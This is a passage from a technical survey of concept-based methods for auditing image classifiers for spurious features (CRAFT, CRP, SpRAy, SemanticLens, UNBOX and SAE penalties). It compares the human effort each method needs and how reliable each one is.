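Once CRAFT has found $W$ for a class, it can break down any new picture into the same concepts, so nobody has to name them again. If a concept looks like a mixture of things, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. This may produce clearer concepts, but also more of them. CRAFT requires non-negative activations. Fel notes that any network with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, meets this condition. A team that moves to a network without ReLU may need a different factorisation.

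For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues describe the concepts as the engine, the saw blade, the human head, vegetation, jeans and the tree trunk. CRAFT supplied only the crops, and the researchers supplied the words. A reader still has to judge the jeans. With ten concepts in each of 1,000 classes, 45 seconds per concept adds up to 125 hours for one person. At five seconds, the pace of the fast ImageNet audit, it would be 14 hours. (Later work gives much of this naming to AI models.)

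### Labelling in small rounds

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptExtract, a system that keeps a person involved in the search for concepts because clusters in a model's activations don't always match anything people would call a concept. It displays thousands of image patches, with similar ones close together, and can highlight patches from images the model got wrong.

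A user who notices orange and black stripes among the errors marks four or five patches that have them and as many that don't. The system makes altered copies of these patches and trains a small network to recognise the stripes, which takes about 50 seconds. The user then corrects the network's most confident mistakes and trains it again. In a test with the concept "dog", the researchers started with ten positive and ten negative patches and added four of each in every later round. Four rounds, including the first, would therefore take 44 labels.

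That is more than the 30 images TCAV needs for a concept, but users can find concepts they hadn't thought of and check that the computer has identified them correctly. Zhao and colleagues also used the concepts to compare DenseNet with ResNet-101, and found that DenseNet did better on images with faces and worse on images with sky.

The table shows what a team using each method has to do after a change. In every case, someone also has to judge whether a new class may depend on each concept.

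| Method | New class in the same model | New dataset | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Reuse the pictures and CAVs | Collect new pictures if the old ones look too different | Reuse the pictures and refit every CAV |
| Network Dissection | Reuse the unit names | Outline concepts in new images | Reuse the outlines and recompute the names |
| ACE and CRAFT | Find and name new concepts | Find the concepts again and name any new ones | Find the concepts again and match or rename them |
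| ConceptExtract | Reuse the concept networks and add missing concepts | Label new patches | Reuse the labelled patches and retrain the concept networks |

### Hundreds of concepts for one prediction

Most of these methods describe a class or a unit, but *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces CRP, which scores concepts for a single prediction. CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back to the pixels, dividing it among the neurons of each layer. CRP treats each channel as a concept and adds up the shares of its neurons, so one backward pass gives a score for every concept in a layer.

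To locate one concept in the picture, CRP repeats the backward pass and blocks the other channels:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j$$

Here $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ passes down to neuron $i$, $z_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for others in that layer. If the "fur" channel accounts for 3 of the 10 points in a "dog" score, its heatmap scores add up to 3.

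For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, but CRP showed that the dotted texture on the body contributed more than any other concept. To help people name a channel, CRP shows them the training images in which it contributed most to a prediction. The name stays useful as long as the model doesn't change, but a judgement about whether the model should rely on the channel may not apply to other classes. In one network, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responded to watermarks in pictures of safes, mops and can openers. The same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

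In a test of CRP, people recruited online, with 25 in each group, had to say whether a black border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, participants were right 89.1% of the time when the border mattered and 72.6% when it didn't. With the next best method, the Grad-CAM heatmap, they were right 74.9% and 52.6% of the time. But participants knew which artefact to look for, which made the task easier. They also rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, possibly because it gave them more to read.

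A full CRP explanation would be much longer than the ones in that study. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) warn in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* that a reader may face hundreds of concepts for each prediction. VGG-16, which both papers use, has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. At five seconds each, reading them all would take about 43 minutes. Reading only the top five would take 25 seconds per prediction, or about 6,900 hours for a million predictions.

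Naming all 512 channels once, at 45 seconds each, would take less than seven hours. After that, an explanation could be a short list of words instead of a page of pictures, though someone would still have to read each list and decide whether the combination made sense.

### Eight, sixteen and thirty-two concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well people handle such lists. They recruited 125 participants online, showed most of them an image with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and asked which concepts were present. A score for each of four classes updated as they answered, and then they guessed which class the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images per class and no concepts.

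| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

When participants were given more concepts, they took longer and missed more of them, and their guesses did not improve. The concept explanations were barely better than example images, which took less time. Participants may have hurried through the long lists, since they spent 2.2 seconds per concept with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32.

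The paper proposes an upper limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on participants' preferences. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The study didn't measure how people perform with more than 32, and guesses were no worse with 32 than with 16. Eight would be a better target for anyone who wants readers to notice the concepts listed. Marking the concepts automatically would save readers time, but they would then depend on the computer's labels.

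*Beyond Patches* (2025) also warns about the burden of reading hundreds of concepts per prediction. It proposes a classifier that groups recurring parts into a set of typical concepts for each class, so readers have fewer to compare. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends CRP to models that outline or box objects in an image. Each box needs its own concept scores, so a photograph with 20 boxes needs 20 explanations.

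*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for small sets of concepts that are enough to produce a prediction, or whose removal would change it. A single prediction can have hundreds or thousands of such sets. Searching every combination of 20 concepts means checking 1,048,576 sets, but allowing at most three concepts per set reduces this to 1,351. The paper finds that the shortest explanations tend to be the ones that most images share. However, the limit excludes valid explanations that need more than three concepts, and the search can only use concepts already in the team's vocabulary.

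## Can clustering reduce the number of explanations a person must read?

Named concepts make an explanation easier to understand, but every prediction still has its own explanation. If many explanations look alike, a person could read a few of each kind and skip the rest. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* proposes a way to do this called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of one class by similarity so that a person can look at a few examples from each group.

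### From heatmaps to groups

The computer first makes an LRP heatmap for every image in the class. It divides each heatmap into a 20 × 20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell, so every heatmap becomes a list of 400 numbers. The results were similar with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

Next, the computer links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, which are the heatmaps with the most similar numbers. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't. To divide the heatmaps into groups while breaking few links, spectral clustering gives each heatmap a number $v_i$ and looks for numbers that keep this sum small:

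$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links inside each group and none between them. Assigning 1 to every heatmap in the first group and 0 to every heatmap in the second makes the sum 0. A single link between the groups would raise the sum to 1. Without that link, giving one heatmap a different value from the other two in its group would make the sum 2, because it is linked to both.

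The best sets of numbers are the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue gives the size of its sum. SpRAy normalises the matrix because some heatmaps have more links than others. Each completely separate group produces an eigenvalue of zero, and groups with only a few links between them produce eigenvalues close to zero. If the first four eigenvalues are tiny and the fifth is much larger, there are probably four groups. SpRAy then uses the eigenvectors as new coordinates for the heatmaps, and an ordinary clustering algorithm assigns each heatmap to a group.

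### Finding the horse tag again

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps formed four clusters. One showed the horse and rider, and another showed hurdles and other objects from riding events. The other two showed the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. The deep network's horse heatmaps formed a single cluster.

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from reading individual heatmaps, so this was a test with a known answer. SpRAy produced the groups, but people had to recognise the tag and the hurdles, so their claim that it summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction" is too generous.

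Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by composition and colour rather than by the tag, because the tag covers only a few pixels. The tag was much more prominent in the heatmaps because the classifier relied on it heavily.

SpRAy also revealed that the deep network had learned to use the padding around photographs as evidence of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output, which confirmed the problem. The researchers had missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, so this is better evidence for clustering than the horse tag.

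### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can look at the eigenvalues for each one and decide which clusters to inspect, but this would take much longer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč et al., 2019) therefore ranks the classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate into clusters, so that people can start with the most suspicious ones.

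Their score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction $u$ along which clusters are furthest apart compared with the spread inside them:

$$J = \frac{u^\top S_b\, u}{u^\top S_w\, u}$$

Here $S_b$ measures how far the cluster averages are from the overall average, and $S_w$ measures how far the heatmaps are from the average of their own cluster. Suppose two clusters contain two heatmaps each, and along one direction the first cluster has values 0 and 2 and the second has values 4 and 6. The cluster averages, 1 and 5, are each 2 away from the overall average of 3, so the numerator is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. Each of the four heatmaps is 1 away from its cluster's average, so the denominator is 4 and the score is 2. If the second cluster had values 2 and 4 instead, the score would fall to 0.5.

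Because nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, Anders and colleagues divided each class into 2 clusters, then 3, and so on up to 30, and averaged the scores to get $\tau$. "Laptop" had the highest $\tau$, 4.77, because it includes many computer-generated pictures of a laptop in exactly the same position. "Stethoscope" was second with 1.28, and "sliding door" was last with 0.41.

The table shows roughly how much reading time clustering and ranking could save, assuming a person spends five seconds on each heatmap and reads five heatmaps from each cluster.

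| What a person reads | Heatmaps | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every ImageNet training image | 1.28 million | 1,800 |
| 30 clusters in each of 1,000 classes | 150,000 | 208 |
| 4 clusters in each of 1,000 classes | 20,000 | 28 |
| 30 clusters in each of the 20 top-ranked classes | 3,000 | 4 |

Clustering takes much less time than reading every heatmap, but the ImageNet audit by Neuhaus and colleagues covered all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. To match that, a team would have to keep the number of clusters small, or trust the ranking and skip most classes. The advantage of clustering is that it uses the heatmap of every image in a class, while the audit showed its reader only the five training images that most activated each component.

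### What the ImageNet clusters contained

In the "garbage truck" class, Anders and colleagues found a cluster of photographs with the same watermark in the bottom left corner. Some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) had digitally rounded corners, and others showed the stole on a wooden mannequin. Many of the jigsaw puzzle images were ordinary pictures with one of three patterns of puzzle pieces pasted over them. Some mountain bike pictures had a grey border, and some carton pictures had Chinese characters across the cartons. Some of these artefacts also appear in the validation images, just as the horse tags appeared in the test images.

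Finding an artefact in a cluster doesn't show how much the model depends on it. To measure this, the researchers added artefacts to images of other classes and used image editing to remove them from images that had them. The table shows the average change in the probability of the artefact's class.

| Class and artefact | Artefact added to other images | Artefact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle, third pattern | +0.954 | −0.931 |
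| Jigsaw puzzle, second pattern | +0.842 | −0.916 |
| Jigsaw puzzle, first pattern | +0.016 | −0.015 |
| Stole, mannequin head | +0.008 | −0.371 |
| Stole, rounded corners | +0.0004 | −0.176 |
| Mountain bike, grey border | +0.0001 | +0.021 |

Two of the puzzle patterns were enough to make the model call almost anything a jigsaw puzzle. The mannequin head mattered in pictures of stoles but had little effect in other pictures, so the model seems to have used it only together with other evidence. The grey border made almost no difference. (The removal results are less precise, since each uses between 10 and 44 images, while most of the addition results use 2,000.)

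A person who trusted the clusters alone would have treated all six artefacts as faults of similar importance. The editing tests prevent that mistake, but they require someone to cut out each artefact, make a version that can be pasted onto other pictures, and repair the pictures it came from. This is practical for a handful of suspicious clusters but would be slow for hundreds.

### How well the ranking works

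In a later version of the paper, Anders and colleagues checked 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged which classes contained a likely spurious feature, then used AUC to measure how well $\tau$ ranked those classes above the others within each set.

The AUC was high for the top 20 classes but close to chance in the other two sets. The researchers attribute the near-chance results to the small number of spurious features in those sets. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator that a class has spurious features, but a low score doesn't guarantee that it has none.

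The result for the random classes deserves more weight than the paper gives it, because those classes cover the whole range of scores and so best test whether the ranking works across ImageNet. The AUC is imprecise because these classes contain few faults, but it gives no reason to think that the class ranked 300th is more suspicious than the one ranked 700th. An auditor can sensibly start at the top of the list but can't use the scores to decide when it is safe to stop.

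A class can also score high for a harmless reason. For "swimming trunks", Anders and colleagues clustered attributions from inside the network instead of image heatmaps. The two clusters that contributed most to the score contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which shouldn't count as evidence of swimming trunks. Someone who looked only at the most distinctive cluster would have found no problem with the class, and the researchers accept that a person still has to make the final decision.

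Researchers tested SpRAy on a cue they had planted in images of handwritten digits. They made ten datasets, and in each they coloured 20% of the images of a single digit. They then trained a model on each dataset and clustered the heatmaps of the coloured digit. Six of the ten datasets had a high separability score. For five of those six, colouring all the validation images cut the model's accuracy to below 30%, so the model had learned to use the colour.

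The sixth was the digit 1, where the score was high although the colour disrupted the model's predictions comparatively little. For the digit 8, the colour disrupted them a lot, but the score was close to zero. SpRAy therefore missed a fault even though the cue was simple and appeared in a fifth of the images.

### One watermark, several clusters

The horse tag formed two clusters because it was in a different place in portrait and landscape photographs. Euclidean distance compares two heatmaps cell by cell, so the same tag in the left and right corners looks like two unrelated patterns. If a watermark could appear in any of ten places, a reader might have to recognise it in ten separate clusters, each smaller and therefore easier to miss.

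The first version of the ImageNet paper compared heatmaps using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which ignores position. It matches the distances between hot points in one heatmap as closely as possible to those in the other. Suppose a tag produces two hot points 10 pixels apart. They are still 10 pixels apart if the tag moves to another corner or the picture is turned upside down, so the measure treats the heatmaps as the same.

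It grouped some patterns regardless of where they appeared, such as the faces of great grey owls and the brightly coloured necks of ring-necked snakes. But Anders and colleagues found these clusters much harder to interpret. A reader knows where to look when every heatmap in a cluster has its hot spot in the bottom left corner, but if the heatmaps share only an abstract shape, the reader has to work out what the highlighted parts of the pictures have in common. They returned to Euclidean distance for the rest of the analysis, so the objection still applies to most of what they found. Rounded corners, borders and a watermark in a fixed corner are also the kinds of artefact Euclidean distance finds most easily, so similar marks in varying places may have gone unnoticed.

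Gromov–Wasserstein distance also takes more computation. A class of 1,300 images has 844,350 pairs of heatmaps, and the computer has to find the best match between the two heatmaps in each pair. If one match took a tenth of a second, a single processor would need about 23 hours for one class and 2.7 years for all 1,000 classes.

Clustering attributions from deeper layers also reduces the problem, because those layers respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. Averaging the attribution over each channel as well discards position completely. But a person can't read such attributions as heatmaps, and has to compare the original images in each cluster to see what they share.

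### Using clusters as labels

Once a team has found a spurious feature, it usually wants to correct the model. Many correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the feature, and labelling images by hand takes time. SpRAy can provide these labels if its clusters separate the images with the feature from those without it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this on small datasets with strong spurious correlations. They used four image collections to make datasets of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In one dataset, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of unsmiling faces had a faint one. Each class had only ten exceptions, eight in the training set and two in the validation set.

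Each of the first four collections also had an asymmetric version, in which the feature was split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. The fifth collection, microscope images of ovarian follicles, was too small to rearrange, so Delzer and Bender used all 1,507 images with their natural imbalance, in which more mature follicles tend to be larger. There were nine datasets in total.

They needed many attempts to get good labels from SpRAy. They tried attributions from different layers, different numbers of eigenvectors and four clustering algorithms, and they inspected plots of the clusters by eye. For four of the nine datasets, nothing they tried gave labels good enough to use. These included both datasets in which hair colour correlated with gender, and the symmetric version of one in which the colour of tissue slides depended on the hospital. (The fourth was one of the two smiling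 datasets, but the paper's text and its results table disagree about which one.)

The failure on the tissue slides is particularly worrying. The uncorrected model was right on 99% of the validation images, but on only 55.3% of a test set with equal numbers from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, where guessing would give 50%. The model was therefore relying heavily on the hospital's colours, yet the clusters didn't separate the hospitals well enough. A colour cast is probably harder to isolate than a watermark because it covers the whole image.

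### What the labelling errors cost

On the other five datasets, Delzer and Bender ran each of four correction methods twice, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does worst. P-ClArC removes the spurious feature's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC trains the model to be less sensitive to that direction.

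They measured accuracy separately in each of the four groups, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, and averaged the results. The table's columns for true labels and SpRAy labels show averages over the four methods.

| Dataset | No correction | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Coloured squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
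| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 75.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.6% | 74.2% |

Across these five datasets, the true labels raised accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and SpRAy's labels raised it by 7.8, about three quarters as much. If the four datasets without usable labels count as no improvement, the fraction falls to about half.

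Some individual datasets showed larger differences than the averages. On the follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with true labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy's, which was worse than leaving the model uncorrected. On the symmetric squares, it did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%). Delzer and Bender think this kind of improvement is mostly noise, because they used the validation images to choose settings and most of the datasets had only two such images for each small group. With two images, one extra mistake lowers the group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5.

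Labels can be accurate overall but poor for the small groups. In a symmetric dataset, each large group has 392 training images and each small one has eight. If SpRAy mislabeled just 2% of a large group, it would put about eight of those images in the small group of the same class. Even if it labeled all eight of the small group's own images correctly, about half the images in that group would be wrong.

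Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), another method in the study, needs none of these labels and had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It alters each image until the model changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If only the watermark has changed, the teacher rejects the new class, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but the study used a second model trained on balanced data. Four altered versions of each of 1,000 images would require 4,000 human judgements, which would take 5.6 hours at five seconds each.

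Labelling 1,000 images by hand at the same speed would take less than an hour and a half, so for a dataset this small, a team that already knows the spurious feature doesn't need SpRAy. A team that doesn't know it would benefit more, but Delzer and Bender doubt that such a team could reproduce their results, because they themselves knew what to look for while they adjusted the settings. This criticism is serious when SpRAy is used to produce labels, but less serious when it is used in an audit, where a person only has to notice one strange cluster.

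### Why rare faults are hard to cluster

For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues linked each heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours. Suppose eight images in a class have a tag. Even if their heatmaps are almost identical, at least three of each heatmap's ten links must go to images without the tag, because there are only seven other tagged images. These links pull the eight heatmaps into a larger group. With 40 tagged images, all ten links could stay within the tagged group.

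Using fewer neighbours would help small groups stand out, but Anders and colleagues found that it also split the rest of the class into too many clusters. A reader would then have more clusters to inspect, most of them meaningless. The problem is worse when a feature such as a watermark varies in position. If 1% of a class of 1,300 images has a watermark, and it can be in any corner, the 13 affected images are divided into groups of about three.

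When a rare cue doesn't form its own cluster, clustering may be no better than reading heatmaps at random. Suppose the 13 watermarked images all end up in a mixed cluster of 100, and the class has 13 clusters of that size. Someone who reads five heatmaps from each cluster reads 65 in total and has about a 50% chance of seeing the watermark. Reading 65 heatmaps chosen at random from the whole class would give a 48% chance.

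A cluster of similar heatmaps is worth investigating because it shows a recurring pattern. People could instead review the heatmaps that are least like any others, but these may simply come from unusual photographs, such as one of a horse seen from above. With only one or two examples, a reader can't tell whether the model has learned a spurious feature or the picture is just strange.

Rare cues can also be hard to separate from genuine ones in the model's activations. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane photographs in a dataset, then tried to find those photographs by looking for outliers in the activations. The AUC was barely above 0.5. When they instead put the patch on photographs of other things and labelled them "airplane", the AUC was 1.0. The model had to rely on the patch alone in those photographs, whereas in real aeroplane photographs it could also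 use the aeroplane. If the method can't find a patch that appears in 25% of a class's images, it is unlikely to find one that appears in 1%.

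## Can AI models name and judge the concepts in place of people?

Clustering and automatic concept discovery still leave people to recognise and name the groups the computer finds. AI models that connect pictures with words can now supply many of these names. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the units of an image classifier.

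### Searching a network's units with words

SemanticLens first runs a dataset through the classifier and keeps the images that activate each unit most. It then uses CRP to crop each image to the part that engaged the unit, leaving out anything with less than 1% of the highest attribution score. A second model, such as CLIP, turns each crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP learned from captioned images, so its embedding of a palm tree photograph is close to its embedding of the words "palm tree". If $E_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$ and $F(x)$ is the embedding of crop $x$, the average represents the unit:

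$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Averaging reduces the influence of background details that appear in only a few crops. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 crops per unit were enough for the average to settle. A layer of 2,048 units therefore needs about 61,000 embeddings, which would take a minute at the speed assumed earlier, plus the time to find and crop the images.

To search for a concept, the user types its name. The computer embeds the text as $p$ and scores each unit by

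$$s(p, \vartheta_k) - s(p_0, \vartheta_k)$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $p_0$ is the embedding of an empty text. If a unit has a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty text, its score is 0.08. Labelling repeats the search with a whole list of concepts. Each unit gets the name with the highest score, or no name if every score is below a threshold.

The same embeddings can show which units in two models are alike. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50, one trained longer than the other. The less trained version used one mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the other had a separate concept for the dog.

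Text search makes it much easier to look for a known problem. Researchers had previously found watermark units more or less by chance, but with SemanticLens they can search for them directly. A search for "person" in the better-trained ResNet50 turned up units for hijabs and dark skin. Labelling also showed that no units matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, although more than a hundred had to do with dogs.

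### An audit of the class "ox"

For an audit, the user lists valid and spurious concepts for a class. For "ox", the valid concepts include curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious ones include palm trees and watermarks. The computer finds each unit's best score on each list, and CRP measures how much the unit contributes to the class. A unit that matches the spurious list and contributes a lot is a likely fault.

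Some of the units that contributed to "ox" didn't match any of the labels. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in the ox photographs. People also wrote the lists of labels and decided which concepts were spurious, so the paper's abstract overstates when it describes SemanticLens as "operating without human input". Still, they had far fewer units to inspect than they would have had without SemanticLens.

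Even inspection by hand left some doubt about what a unit meant. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in one layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, but elsewhere they list neuron 179 in the same layer under the concept "Indian person". This may be a numbering mistake, or the neuron may respond to both.

To test how much the spurious concepts mattered, the researchers generated pictures of them with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and measured how well the "ox" score separated these pictures from real photographs of oxen. With one concept in each picture, the AUC was above 0.98, so a palm tree or a cart alone rarely scored as high as a real ox. When each picture showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the pictures.

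The audit also covered 26 other ImageNet classes, and the classifier used some spurious or background concepts in every one. Snow contributed to "shovel", children to "screwdriver" and Black people to "steel drum". As with the artefacts in the ImageNet clusters, someone still has to test how much each cue affects the predictions.

### Removing the units is not enough

The researchers also audited a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They based the valid concepts on the ABCDE rule, a guide to spotting melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The spurious concepts included hairs, rulers and plasters. Units for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the "other" class, while a unit for measurement scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

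The team tried two corrections. The first removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output. The second removed training images with artefacts and retrained the network on images with artefacts pasted on at random. Both improved accuracy on images without artefacts, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

But removing the units did little to reduce the network's reliance on the artefacts. When the researchers added a red tint to images of other conditions, accuracy on them still fell by more than 20%, probably because the remaining units carried much of the same information. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect, so a team that correctly identifies suspicious units may still be unable to fix the model by deleting them.

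### When the embedding model does not know the subject

SemanticLens can only give good labels if its embedding model represents the subject well. For the melanoma audit, the researchers used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, but some specialised fields have no such model. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using the classifier's own embeddings instead, though these may be less well organised. An ordinary image classifier also can't embed words, so users would be unable to search by text.

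The embedding model may also have biases. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which every 5 was red and every 8 was green. They moved parts of the classifier into CLIP and checked which captions fitted the images best. The captions showed that the classifier relied on colour. But after the researchers retrained the classifier on greyscale digits, CLIP still sometimes matched the digits with captions describing them as red or green. Shape was now the dominant concept, so the overall conclusion was correct despite these errors.

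A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. A person will probably look at a unit that detects rulers if it has no label, but if it is labeled "regular border", it will pass as a valid sign of a harmless lesion and nobody will have a reason to check it.

Labels are also unreliable for units that respond to several unrelated things, because the average embedding may not be close to any of them. SemanticLens can flag some of these units by measuring how similar their crops are to one another. In user studies with more than 218 participants, measures of this kind correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. These measures help decide which units a person should inspect, but they don't show that the labels are right for units whose crops are similar.

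### Describing a classifier from its outputs

SemanticLens needs access to the classifier's internal activations, which outside auditors often don't have. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities a classifier returns. The system writes a description, generates an image from it, and submits the image to the classifier. It then revises the description to raise the probability of the chosen class.

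Let $s_t$ be the class probability at step $t$ and $\bar{s}_{t-1}$ a moving average of the earlier ones. The trend is

$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}$$

UNBOX also measures how far the probability is below a target, normally 1%. If the probability is now 0.4% and the average was 0.1%, the trend is positive, but the probability is still 0.6 percentage points below the target. UNBOX then writes an instruction to keep going in the same direction and make larger changes. One language model agent suggests changes, and another rewrites the description. UNBOX also takes individual words from successful descriptions, generates an image from each, and keeps the five that score highest.

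The researchers tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes and compared the words it produced with the class names and with real images of each class. The table shows the similarity scores for a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), alongside three methods that need more access to the model. CLIP-Dissect and WWW label individual neurons, and DEXTER uses the model's weights to search for descriptions.

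| Method | Access needed | Class name, ResNet50 | Class name, ViT | Images, ResNet50 | Images, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and data | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and data | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Outputs only | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

UNBOX did well for a method with so little access, but these scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. The ResNet50 often recognised "snorkel" by water, waves or sea animals. A faithful description of that classifier would mention the sea, so it might score lower than one that just said "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A low score could come from a bad description or from an accurate description of a bad classifier.

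The image generator adds another uncertainty. If the word "snorkel" usually produces a picture of someone in the sea, the classifier's response doesn't show whether it recognised the snorkel or the water. An auditor would need pictures of a snorkel on a table and of the sea without a snorkel to find out which it was.

A better test is whether the descriptions help correct a known bias. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, most of which match the bird's usual habitat. UNBOX identified "branch" as a cue for landbirds and "water" as a cue for waterbirds. Using such words to sort the training images into groups, then retraining the classifier with Group DRO, gave 88.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true group labels. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the same method gave 90.0%, compared with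 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% with the true labels. The correction required the training data and a new training run, so an outside auditor could find the bias this way but not fix it.

UNBOX also takes a lot of computing time. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end GPUs, and a class can take up to 1,000 steps, or about 4.2 hours. Covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes could take up to 174 days on that hardware, although many searches would stop early. The researcher in the fast ImageNet audit needed 13 hours, but also needed access to the model's internals. UNBOX also has trouble with cues that are hard to put into words. It failed on "howler monkey", where the classifier seemed to depend on subtle textures in the foliage.

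### Choosing which concepts a model may use

Whether a classifier should use a cue depends on what the label is supposed to mean, so naming the cue isn't enough to decide this. People can tell an AI model what the classifier is for and ask it to make that decision.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automate the search for spurious concepts in a chest X-ray classifier. The researchers, at the company Goodfire, start from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. They use the spurious features it reveals to change how the classifier learns. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\nu$ is a concept's attribution, the new loss is

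$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling a concept's attribution makes its penalty four times as large. The model can still represent the concept, but training discourages it from using the concept to make its decision. In the same way, a model that screens job applications could recognise an applicant's gender without letting it affect the result.

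On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, the method reached the highest accuracy the researchers could expect for the worst group when an irrelevant feature was confounded with the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the automatic search found the feature that mattered most there, but weaker evidence that its other choices were right, because penalizing a harmless feature might not affect accuracy in this test. A radiologist could review the chosen features directly, which the accuracy test does not do.

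Training can also make an old label obsolete. Fel and colleagues found that a concept sometimes moved to a different direction in the model's activations after training, so the original detector no longer detected it. Fitting a new linear detector fixed this in most settings. A team that uses concept labels to correct a model therefore has to recheck the labels afterwards.

An AI model could reduce the work of judging concepts even if people make the final decisions. Suppose that 12.6% of 10,000 concept-class pairs are spurious, the same rate as in the first full ImageNet audit. If an AI judge correctly classifies 90% of both the spurious and the valid pairs, it flags 2,008 for review. A person who spends 45 seconds on each pair could check these in about 25 hours, instead of 125 hours for all 10,000.

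The judge would also miss 126 spurious pairs. Checking a random 200 of the pairs that passed would reveal about three of these, which would give the team a rough estimate of the error rate but leave the rest undetected.

### An AI judge and three researchers

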